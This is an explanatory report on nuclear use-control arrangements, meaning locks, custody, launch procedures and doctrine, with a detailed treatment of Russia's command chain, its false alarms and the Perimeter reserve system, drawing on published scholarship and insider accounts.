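# Nuclear use-control arrangements in Russia, China, Pakistan and India

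## What restrains the use of a nuclear weapon, and how outsiders know

Use control means the devices, rules and custody arrangements that determine who can use a nuclear weapon and when. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 of these were deployed, which SIPRI defines as being on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest were in central storage. Of the deployed warheads, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

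Russia, China, Pakistan and India restrain the use of their nuclear weapons in quite different ways, and all four disclose far less about how they do so than the United States does. The differences matter to anyone who has to guess how one of these states would react to an attack on something it values, such as a missile base or, more recently, the data centres and staff of an AI project.

### Always and never

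People inside the US nuclear programme talk of the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook. Weapons must always work when they are supposed to and never go off when they are not. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee why both requirements are essential. He argued that a rival has a powerful reason to strike early in a crisis if it believes a clever first strike would leave an arsenal unusable, while a single unauthorised explosion could set off the war that the arsenal exists to prevent.

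Measures that ensure an authorised order is carried out are called positive control. Measures against accidental or unauthorised use are negative control. (American officials also use "positive control" loosely, for safe custody in general; the physicist Zia Mian, in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, keeps to the narrower sense, which is the more useful one.)

The two conflict most plainly when leaders fear decapitation, an attack that destroys the leadership or its communications before any order can go out. A state can protect against this by building bunkers, spare command posts and hardened radio links. According to Mian, the United States spent almost $200 billion on its strategic command and communications. A much cheaper remedy is pre-delegation, in which the leader authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The weapons can then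 still be used after an attack on the capital. But pre-delegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, and one of them may be, in Feaver's words, "confused in the fog of battle". Arceneaux, a scholar of nuclear command systems, sees the greatest danger to stability in states that give lower commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

The US Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. Use control is mostly about people, and nobody can give a comparable figure for the chance that an officer will disobey.

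### Four kinds of brake

The best-known technical restraint is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock in or on a weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Later models, Mian writes, use codes of six or twelve digits and allow only a limited number of tries. The PAL came out of American unease about weapons stationed in Europe, some of them already loaded on allied aircraft. President Kennedy halted further shipments to allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. In June 1962 he ordered the locks for every weapon assigned to NATO commands, American or allied. The White House papers behind that order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), include a memorandum by the science adviser Jerome Wiesner. It lists what a link might achieve, from easiest to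 hardest: stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal requirement of US control, stop unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available hardware, an electro-mechanical lock set to a number, would probably stop the psychotic and deter the troops. Defeating an organised seizure would take a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. A PAL restrains only people who don't have the code, and Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it and that the president could release it to the custodian in the field if circumstances demanded.

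A code requirement can be placed outside the warhead. American missile and submarine crews need a launch code from outside the crew, and Soviet designers built a comparable requirement into the chain of command.

Storing warheads in a depot and missiles in a garrison physically restrains their use. Somebody has to fetch the warhead, drive it over and fit it, which takes time and many people. Early bombs had a smaller separation within the weapon itself, because a crew had to insert a key component shortly before use. "Sealed-pit" designs removed this step. Mian traces the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock, to the complete, ready-to-use weapons that were then kept on aircraft waiting at the end of a runway. The code thus replaced a separation that engineers had removed. A good lock can also make a government more comfortable keeping its weapons ready for use. Fred Iklé, an early advocate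 of such locks, argued in the late 1950s that they would allow "substantial gains in readiness".

Organisational restraints divide custody, so that one body holds the warheads and another holds the launchers. The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019) that President Truman did this in the crudest way in the first years after 1945, by not giving the bombs to the military at all.

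Procedural restraints are rules about who must be present, who must agree, and who may do nuclear work. The two-person rule forbids anyone to handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone, and the American version requires each person to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. On the Titan II missile, the crew had to turn two keys at once, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*). Higher in the chain of command, consent rules make an order invalid until a second official or a council approves it. Screening restricts who may do nuclear work. According to Mian, the United States withdrew clearance each year between 1975 and 1990 from 3 to 5 per cent of the military personnel it had approved for such work.

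How well these controls work depends on who is trying to misuse the weapon. A thief who takes a warhead from a depot has no missile and, if the weapon has a PAL, no code, although Wiesner thought the early locks could not stop a capable group with time and a workshop. Two-person rules and codes sent from outside are meant to stop a rogue crew. A rebellious general is harder to stop, because a general can give orders to both key-holders. A rival organisation outside the general's command can prevent this if it holds the warheads or the codes, but where one service holds everything, protection depends on loyalty.

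Nearly all of these brakes fail against a hasty leader, because they test whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. Wellerstein finds that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order use appears to rest with one person. In the United States, the defence secretary advises, but a determined president can bypass the secretary. One reason for this arrangement is that a leader under attack may have only minutes to act. Another is that if several people must agree, an enemy might hope to disable the system by killing one of them. Required consent is the only brake designed to check a hasty leader. Separate storage helps by accident, because someone can object during the hours it takes to move warheads.

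### Why submarines and canisters matter

A warhead is mated when it is fitted to its missile or loaded on its aircraft, and de-mated when it is kept apart. Two types of modern equipment make states more likely to mate warheads in peacetime.

A missile submarine relies on staying hidden at sea. Returning to port for warheads in a crisis would give up that concealment, so a patrol meant to deter has to carry them from the start. Custody can then be divided only within the submarine, among a crew that may be out of contact for long periods. On land, canisters also create pressure to install warheads in advance. A canister is a sealed tube that protects a missile in storage and on the road and also serves as its launch tube. Opening it to install a warhead at the last moment would lose much of the speed it was built to provide. This does not prove that canistered missiles carry warheads, and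 a sealed tube looks the same from outside either way. Kristensen and Korda treat India's canisters and submarine patrols as signs that it could be moving towards mating some warheads with missiles in peacetime.

Warheads stored in a depot are safe from thieves and accidents but make a convenient target, while dispersing them makes them harder to hit and easier to lose control of. Khan (2019), a former Pakistani brigadier, takes this paradox from the political scientist Scott Sagan in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. The case for keeping warheads in depots therefore weakens as a rival gets better at finding and striking those depots.

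### Three moments at which to launch

Missiles take about thirty minutes to travel between Russia and the United States. A state under attack can respond at three points during or after that time.

| Timing | When the missiles leave | What the leader knows | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before the first explosion | Only what the sensors report | Little, because nothing has yet landed |
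| Launch under attack | After the first confirmed explosions, while the attack continues | That the attack is real, though not its full size | Missiles and command links able to work amid nuclear blasts |
| Retaliation after ride-out | After the whole attack, perhaps much later | The damage, and probably who caused it | Enough weapons, and someone with authority to order their use |

American usage often doesn't distinguish between the first two rows of the table. During the Cold War, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both launch on warning and launch under attack as a launch after an attack is detected but before the first warhead arrives, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In American sources, "launch under attack" usually means what the table calls launch on warning.

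A country that launches on warning fires its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, so the warheads hit empty silos. But this leaves little time to decide. War on the Rocks, a defence journal, estimates that the American launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves about twenty-five for everything else. Most of that is spent detecting the attack and checking for a false alarm. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates that the president has two or three minutes at best to decide, and the missiles cannot be called back. The US warning system produced a famous false alarm on 9 November 1979. That autumn William Odom, then a White House aide, advised cancelling the option because the sensors were "just not good enough". His advice was not followed, and a later directive by President Reagan made the policy deliberately vague. The United States would not rely on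 launching irrevocably on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure.

Defenders of prompt launch reply that a president can always choose to wait for better information (Congressional Research Service 2024). Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, wanted a firmer arrangement, with a delayed-response option that would relieve pressure on the decision. Waiting is safe only if enough weapons would survive an attack. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly swore that the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant buying 10,000 missiles.

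A state that keeps its warheads in depots cannot launch on warning or under attack unless it has mated them to missiles beforehand, so it has in effect chosen to ride out a surprise attack. Geography can also rule out these options. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan would reach major cities in a few minutes, which is too little time for the American sequence to begin.

### How outsiders know

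Historians studying US arrangements can often use declassified orders and memoranda. Wellerstein judges that no other nuclear power has released anything comparable, and the National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as "largely undocumented". Most of the evidence on Russia, China, Pakistan and India is of a weaker kind.

Memoirs and insider accounts are the best guide to how a system is meant to work, because only insiders have seen the procedures. But these accounts become outdated, and insiders have loyalties and gaps in their knowledge. Even Khan, who served in Pakistan's army, writes only that its warheads "likely have some codes" built in. An account deserves more weight when a second insider independently confirms it or when later documents match it.

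Official statements show what a government wants others to believe. Published laws and command structures are stronger evidence than speeches because they bind officials at home, but neither reveals much about devices. In 2006 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the military body in charge of Pakistan's arsenal, said that its weapons had locks analogous to PALs, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

Satellite imagery can show large objects such as silos, garrisons and submarines at the pier, but not a code or the contents of a closed canister. Even a visible change in posture can be ambiguous, because a state may raise its alert to prepare a launch, to warn an opponent, or to protect its forces from a strike it fears (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

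US intelligence claims cover more than imagery does, including exercises and loading practices. But the government publishes its conclusions without the evidence, and it has a stake in how threatening its rivals appear. Independent estimates such as SIPRI's are more open about method and doubt, but they sometimes draw on the same US claims. Kristensen and Korda's estimate that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads rests partly on Pentagon assessments and on what US officials told them in private, so its agreement with the Pentagon is not independent confirmation. Outside analysts also have less data to work with since New START, the treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

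Outsiders should therefore be more confident about some restraints than others. Separate storage of warheads leaves traces they can see, and the law often sets out who has custody. For codes, and for how an officer would actually respond to an unusual order, they seldom have more evidence than someone's claim.

Assurances about nuclear control usually come from a party with an interest in being believed. Pakistan has to persuade Washington that no militant or mutinous officer could obtain a weapon. India wants to be seen as a responsible power under firm civilian rule. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is easier to believe if its warheads are in storage. Moscow gains if rivals think both that no officer can launch without authorization and that retaliation is certain. These motives are inferences, but they all favour overstating control. In a crisis the incentive can reverse,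 because a threat is more frightening when the other side is unsure who controls the weapons.

Governments may also overstate their control in good faith. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter rules from above give units more reason to invent work-arounds, which their superiors may never hear about. General Lee Butler, who once commanded US strategic nuclear forces, recalled "a sense of infallibility" among the people running them. Mian notes that in December 1994 a lapse aboard a US airborne command centre reportedly compromised the unlock codes for those forces.

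## Russia: the General Staff's codes and the path from warning to launch

For about a decade, the main safeguard against a Soviet officer misusing a nuclear weapon was that the weapon was stored unassembled. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the weapons industry kept the components, specialised crews assembled them, and the military received a finished weapon only when it needed one. Pavel Podvig, a physicist who runs the independent Russian Nuclear Forces Project, infers that releasing a weapon in those years required a joint decision by political and military leaders.

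In 1958 the government gave this work to a new body, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which still does it. The directorate is a distinct branch of the armed forces, so the units that guard the warheads are separate from those that fly the bombers or fire the missiles. At first the warheads stayed in its depots. Early ballistic missiles stood on duty without them, and on orders the directorate's staff would have taken the warheads to an agreed point and fitted them there. In the navy, however, ships' crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes and missiles once these were on board.

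Silo-based intercontinental missiles ended the separation of warheads from missiles in the second half of the 1960s. The directorate's specialists now fitted the warhead as soon as the missile was in its silo, then handed the armed missile over to the crew. From then on, a code had to replace separation as the safeguard, as it did on ready-loaded American aircraft. Unlike a convoy from a depot, a code can reach a silo within minutes, possibly while nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.

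Orders already carried codes, which units checked against codes issued in advance by the General Staff, the armed forces' central command body. These only let an honest crew confirm that an order was genuine. The weapons had no locks comparable to permissive action links until much later, and launch orders travelled over ordinary military communications. For some years, then, probably little except discipline restrained the crews of armed missiles. Podvig finds that the military gave command procedures little thought in the 1960s. It assumed that a crisis would leave time to pass orders down and, if necessary, to delegate the authority to launch.

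A quarrel between missile design bureaus, known as the "small civil war", forced a proper review. A high-level commission recommended riding out an attack before retaliating, which requires a command system that can still transmit orders after the first explosions. The system's designers considered, among other things, how many people should take part in a decision. Gennady Khromov, a long-serving official of the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, told Podvig in 2002 that their design target was to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

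Russia still relies on storage to control the rest of its arsenal. Podvig writes that it keeps its non-strategic weapons apart from their launchers, and that its aircraft have never patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. The directorate would have to deliver such a weapon before forces could use it. Russian and Belarusian forces rehearsed this delivery with mock warheads in May 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026).

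### From alarm to launch order

Much of what outsiders know about the launch sequence comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet missile forces who published a book on nuclear command in 2003. Podvig relies on the book for most of the important steps and uses Khromov as a second insider source. Both men described the Soviet system, but Podvig thinks its basic operation has probably stayed the same, though some procedures may differ today.

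Writers often mix up the system's three code names. Tsypkin (2004) defines them in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, following Yarynich. Kazbek is the wider communications system, covering everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. Kavkaz is the network that connects senior leaders while they decide, and Cheget is the briefcase terminal through which they authorise use. Russian Defense Policy's *Kavkaz, Perimeter, and 'Dead Hand'* summarises an account by a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, who dates the briefcase's introduction to 1983 and writes that it was meant to let leaders act if a sudden attack left them no time to reach a command post.

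The early-warning system first raises an alarm and grades it, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers at the command centres of the early-warning army and the air defence forces may evaluate the alarm before it goes further, although the system may forward the most serious alarms automatically. Duty officers at the General Staff's central command post then validate the alarm and connect the leaders in a conference call over Kavkaz.

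If the leaders agree, they use their briefcases to send the preliminary command. In peacetime the launch system physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects the system so that a later order can pass through, but it launches nothing itself. Leaders can therefore send it in response to an alarm they are not yet sure about. The command also gives a reserve command post conditional authority to act if the leadership is lost.

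The General Staff then waits for confirmation, which it expects to be nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Even after that, the leaders may decide not to retaliate. Khromov thought they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists the codes in a launch order: a unique code to prove the order authentic, a code for the chosen mode of operation, and the unblocking codes, without which launch equipment will not fire. The General Staff sends them all down the chain of command and over backup channels to the missile launchers, and through relay stations to submarines and bombers.

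| Step | Who acts or must agree | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Early-warning officers, perhaps with the air defence command | Which alarms go up automatically |
| Validation | Duty officers at the General Staff's central command post | How much freedom they have to dismiss an alarm |
| Conference call | Probably the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | Whether all three must take part, and what happens if one is out of reach |
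| Preliminary command | The leaders on the call | Whether one or two of them would be enough |
| Confirmation | The General Staff, from sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Whether Russia would still wait for this today |
| Launch order with unblocking codes | The leaders decide and the General Staff transmits | Whether anything would physically stop the General Staff from sending the codes on its own |

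The 2001 chapter also describes a lock on the leaders themselves. The president, as supreme commander, could issue the launch order and the codes only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. Normally satellites would detect the launches and radars would confirm them. Radars could also trigger the signal alone, under somewhat stricter criteria, because the satellites did not cover every possible launch site.

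In a first strike there would be no incoming attack to produce the signal, so someone at the General Staff's central command post would have to generate it by hand, on orders from both the president and the defence minister. This rule left a first strike possible but allowed the military leadership to stop a president who wanted to launch one alone. Such a check on a hasty leader is rare, so the rule would be important if it exists, but the evidence for it is thin. According to a note to the chapter, there is "almost no information" about the command system, and the description comes mainly from a 1995 book by the American analyst Bruce Blair. Podvig does not repeat the rule in his 2025 paper, which describes the leaders waiting for explosions.

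### Whether the generals need the politicians

Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became the best-known Western authority on Soviet nuclear command, was much less reassuring about who controlled the codes. He wrote in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control* in the late 1990s that the General Staff physically held them and could start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities". It could send the codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who would then carry out the launch, or it could fire land-based missiles by remote control from war rooms near Moscow, at Chekhov or at Penza, without involving the crews. Blair also cited a CIA warning that the codes might be fairly widely distributed among alternative command centres, and that some submarine crews might be able to launch without them.

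The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* makes the same claims, often in nearly the same words. It lists Blair's paper among its sources, so it is not independent support.

The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, published in 1992, distinguishes authorising controls, such as the briefcase, which convey permission, from enabling controls, the codes that let a missile fire. It compares the two to legal ownership and physical possession, and argues that the generals had possession. According to Podvig and Yarynich, however, the launch system cannot carry an order until the preliminary command has connected it, and that command needs the leadership's authorisation.

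These views are closer than they look, because two of the three briefcase holders in Soviet times were soldiers, so "the leadership" was never purely civilian. They differ on whether the equipment would accept a preliminary command given without the president. Blair writes of permission from the president, the defence minister *or* the chief of the General Staff, and Timoshenko also describes one of the three pressing the button. Podvig describes the participants reaching agreement. He thinks it "almost certain" that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone, but admits that there is no reliable information on who must be on the call.

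The attempted coup of August 1991 came closest to testing this. The officers with Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase were in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from his holiday home in Crimea. At 16:32 on 18 August they lost nearly all their communications. The senior officer on duty, Vladimir Kirillov, later testified that Valentin Varennikov, a general who took part in the coup, told him this was as it should be and would last 24 hours. The next day the General Staff flew the operators and the terminal, its memory erased, back to Moscow.

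Two witnesses disagree about how this affected the arsenal. Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division responsible for the president's link, testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Military-Industrial Commission, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without presidential authorisation. Tsypkin found both statements in a book by the coup plotters' prosecutors. One of them, Valentin Stepankov, sided with Maslyukov and concluded that army and KGB generals had controlled the nuclear forces throughout.

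The Moscow Times also emphasized Boldyrev's calm. He learned of the breakdown shortly after 17:00, asked someone to look into it and went home. His reaction is consistent with the General Staff not needing the president, but equally consistent with his not expecting an American attack that evening. Boldyrev and Maslyukov may both be right, if losing the terminal blocked the normal procedure but left a reserve one in place.

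Accounts of who held control over the next three days differ as well. Blair says it was Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, both of whom supported the coup. Tsypkin cites Yarynich's claim that operators in Moscow deactivated the two men's briefcases, and also reports that the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force agreed to block any order from the plotters. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had personally changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. After the coup failed, all of these men had a reason to claim credit for keeping the weapons safe.

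Tsypkin concludes that technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize the arsenal, and that the weakness was political. The KGB, which controlled the president's telephone lines, cut them, and the nuclear officers went along with it. Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB, and by 2004 Vladimir Putin had put the leadership's bodyguards and communications under a protection service that answers only to the president.

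Blair reports that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union tested a link that would have let top politicians bypass the General Staff and fire some land-based missiles directly, to save a few minutes. Podvig believes the finished system did not allow this.

### Does Russia launch on warning?

The 2001 chapter described launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine. By 2025 Podvig had concluded that Soviet planners considered and rejected it. The change owes a lot to Khromov, who handwrote corrections in a copy of the Russian edition. Podvig published two of these notes through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019).

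Part of the problem was translation. Russian has separate terms for launch on warning (*vstrechnyy udar*), launch under attack (*otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*) and retaliation after ride-out (*otvetnyy udar*). Western and Russian writers had often taken *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* to mean launch on warning. Khromov corrected this, explaining that leaders could order such a strike "only after first nuclear explosions" on their own territory. Even this option was new in the early 1980s. It required missiles hardened to fly through the effects of nearby explosions, and according to Khromov the hardening programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had.

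Podvig also argues that geography limited Soviet warning time. The Soviet Union had no forward radars like those of the United States, so its radars detected missiles late. The satellites added later could confirm an attack but could not give leaders much more time to decide. It would have made sense for planners in that position to build a system that didn't depend on a decision before the first impact.

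Khromov knew the programme from the inside, and Podvig has found nothing in the Soviet documents available to him that contradicts Khromov's information. But other informed people have described launch on warning as a working option. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, urged the American and Russian presidents to abandon it together and to stop holding exercises for it. His appeal would make little sense if Russia had no such option. Blair wrote that Russian forces regularly practised a sequence in which the president decided within 10 minutes and missiles were launched within 15.

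This reflects a disagreement about how much retaliation is enough. Blair thought the General Staff feared that only a small number of weapons, perhaps tens, would survive a systematic attack. In the late 1990s Russia usually had two missile submarines at sea and one or two regiments of mobile missiles out of their garages, so Blair saw strong pressure to "use or lose" the rest. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive and judged that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that is enough to deter an attack, the military could tolerate losing most of its force and would not need to launch quickly. Podvig has the better evidence on Soviet thinking, but Blair was describing a much weaker Russia, whose generals may have judged differently.

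### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The system had entered service only nine months earlier. Its computers automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff's central command post. The duty officer at the satellite centre, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm the launches. Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, and expected a real one to involve many more missiles. He reported a false alarm. A commission later blamed software that had misread difficult lighting conditions.

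Podvig thinks the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. He argues that other officers would probably have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, and that the most leaders could have done on a warning alone was send the preliminary command. The second argument depends on Podvig being right about the procedure. Even the preliminary command would have removed the physical barrier to a launch at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

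Similar but less famous errors occurred in the 1970s. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The system reported a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, and the army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. One obeyed. The others fortunately recognised the mistake, but this also means that officers were used to deciding for themselves which orders to believe.

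The Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 is harder to reconstruct. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected a large rocket launched to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the radar's operators had probably not received it. In the Federation of American Scientists' dramatic version, the alert activated all three briefcases, and Yeltsin and his advisers followed the rocket on their terminals until about two minutes before the deadline for a launch decision. Blair gives much the same account and describes the incident as the Russian system's first countdown to a launch decision.

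Podvig doubts most of this. The warning system apparently did raise an alarm, and word of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow. The claim about the briefcase came from Yeltsin, who made it the next day. Podvig knows of no disinterested and informed source who has confirmed it. He has some evidence that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin on the day after the launch, and cites a 2014 message from Blair, who had done most to spread the dramatic version. That version has now lost much of its support. Yeltsin also had a motive for making the claim, since possession of the briefcase had become a symbol of political authority. Tsypkin notes that when Yeltsin had heart surgery in 1996, his staff made a public show of his taking it back.

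Neither event settles the argument about launch on warning, because in both cases the process appears to have stopped before any preliminary command, and the rival accounts differ only about what would happen after that command. The alarms are better evidence about the duty officers, who distrusted their equipment and did not expect a war. That distrust could weaken as the equipment improves, and whether officers expect a war depends on politics. Podvig judges US-Russian hostility to be the most intense since the Cuban missile crisis.

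### What the 2020 and 2024 doctrines permit

Russia's published policy is evidence against Podvig's reading of the system. The deterrence policy that Putin approved in June 2020 listed four conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The first was the receipt of "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The second was an enemy's use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them. The third was enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt retaliation by the nuclear forces. The fourth was a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state.

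The November 2024 version kept this structure but widened the conditions. Russia may now also respond to reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and similar weapons that cross its border. The condition for a nuclear response to a conventional attack became a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Russian commentary *Russia Widened the Conditions of Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Savenko, 2026) points out that the public text gives no scale for deciding when a threat is critical and leaves each decision to the president.

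The condition on critical sites applies most directly to attacks short of nuclear war. It doesn't require the attacker to use nuclear weapons, or even explosives. The Russian word *vozdeystvie*, which official translations give as "attack", means any action that affects something, and could cover sabotage or a cyber operation. The idea predates 2020, since the 1993 military doctrine warned that deliberate threats to strategic nuclear forces, the early-warning system, nuclear power plants or the chemical industry could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. Ukraine has since attacked both radars and bombers, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons.

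These are conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. They don't commit it to doing so or describe what the General Staff would do in the minutes after an alarm. In October 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said the doctrine contained all the scenarios and "algorithms" for nuclear use, according to Moskva 24's *Russian Foreign Ministry Urges NATO Not to Push the Situation to Its Harshest Phase* (2026). But the public text doesn't mention the preliminary command, the codes or who must join the call. It gives the decision to the president, whereas the insiders describe a system designed so that no leader could act alone. Both could be true if the president alone has the legal authority but the equipment requires other people to take part.

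Russia also writes these texts for foreign readers. Podvig suggests that the clause on reliable launch data may be meant to make an attacker less certain of success, and does not necessarily mean that Russia prefers to launch on warning. Soviet planners were put off the idea because geography makes radar warning come late, and a new clause in a doctrine does not change that. But Russia is technically able to launch on warning, and a leader who had publicly claimed the right to do so might feel bound to use it.

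Outsiders have long suspected that Russia's secret nuclear policy differs from its published one. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* traces some of the suspicion about the earlier, classified policy to a 2010 debate within the Russian leadership. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of the security council, wanted to keep the option of a pre-emptive strike, but Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, thought such a threat would not be credible.

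Published conditions for nuclear use can also restrain a government when it comes under diplomatic pressure. Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Putin ordered the strategic forces to a higher state of readiness. General Staff officers can raise readiness well before any preliminary command, so the order did not necessarily bring a launch closer. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the order, and that Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began to cite the doctrine's conditions.

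In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Podvig, it had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces at the time. American officials saw the new Soviet missiles and did not believe the promise, and Soviet leaders never tried to explain to them that the Soviet command system was designed to wait for an attack before launching.

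## Perimeter: a reserve system for launching after the leadership is lost

Russia's ordinary launch sequence requires leaders to be alive and reachable when the General Staff confirms an attack, but an enemy might kill them first. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet decision-making was so centralised that losing the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation.

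Soviet officials worried about losing the leadership in an attack in the early 1980s, when the United States was deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitaly Kataev, who worked in the Central Committee's defence department, reasoned that the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. His department considered those years a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records his recollections from a series of interviews for the Pentagon.

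Perimeter is a reserve communications channel that the Soviet Union built so it could still order a nuclear launch after its leadership was lost. It relies on command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter and broadcast the launch order in flight.

### The command rockets

Once Perimeter's command post receives the appropriate order, its command rockets take off and transmit the launch order and authorising codes over the missile fields for a reported 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too, either directly or through relay stations. The order can get through even if an attack has destroyed every cable and radio mast between Moscow and the silos. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who was responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues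 that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary silos.

Work on the rockets began in 1974 at a design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Defense System* (Goldmanis, 2015). Goldmanis writes for a website about mysterious radio stations and relies heavily on *The Dead Hand*, a history by the journalist David Hoffman, so this is second-hand evidence.

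The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials confirmed key details. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, forty minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. According to Goldmanis, the system entered service in 1985.

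The test showed that a rocket could relay an order to a distant missile, but not who or what would give that order in a war, which is the main point in dispute. Silos without crews have added to the confusion. In a 2006 exchange with a reader, Podvig agreed that missiles could launch without their local crews, but said this had little or nothing to do with automatic retaliation.

### Three conditions for a launch

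The 2001 chapter lists three conditions under which a command centre could order a launch without hearing from the president:

- The president must have authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command.
- Sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory, from seismic signals and other effects.
- The equipment must confirm that contact with the president has been lost.

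The centre could then launch with its own authorising codes. In his 2025 paper, Podvig draws on Yarynich's book to describe a stricter version, in which the reserve command post would also have to establish that the General Staff's central command post was gone.

In Blair's account, the radio station could act by itself only after the General Staff had sent it one component of the unlock codes in a crisis, which suggests that the advance authorisation is more than a legal formality. If Blair is right, officers at the station could not start a war in peacetime. The chapter refers to the centre's "own" codes but does not make clear whether the centre already holds a complete set.

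### A machine or a duty officer?

Soviet designers considered systems like the one in the popular "Dead Hand" story, in which a computer detects that Moscow has been destroyed and launches all remaining weapons. Under the original plan for Perimeter, a leader who received the first signs of an attack could start a countdown, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The planners rejected this plan because they could not be sure of stopping the countdown after a false alarm.

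Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that his team had designed another automatic trigger, to launch the command rockets when seismic, light and radiation sensors indicated an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, evidently chief of the General Staff by then, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, and the trigger "was never realized".

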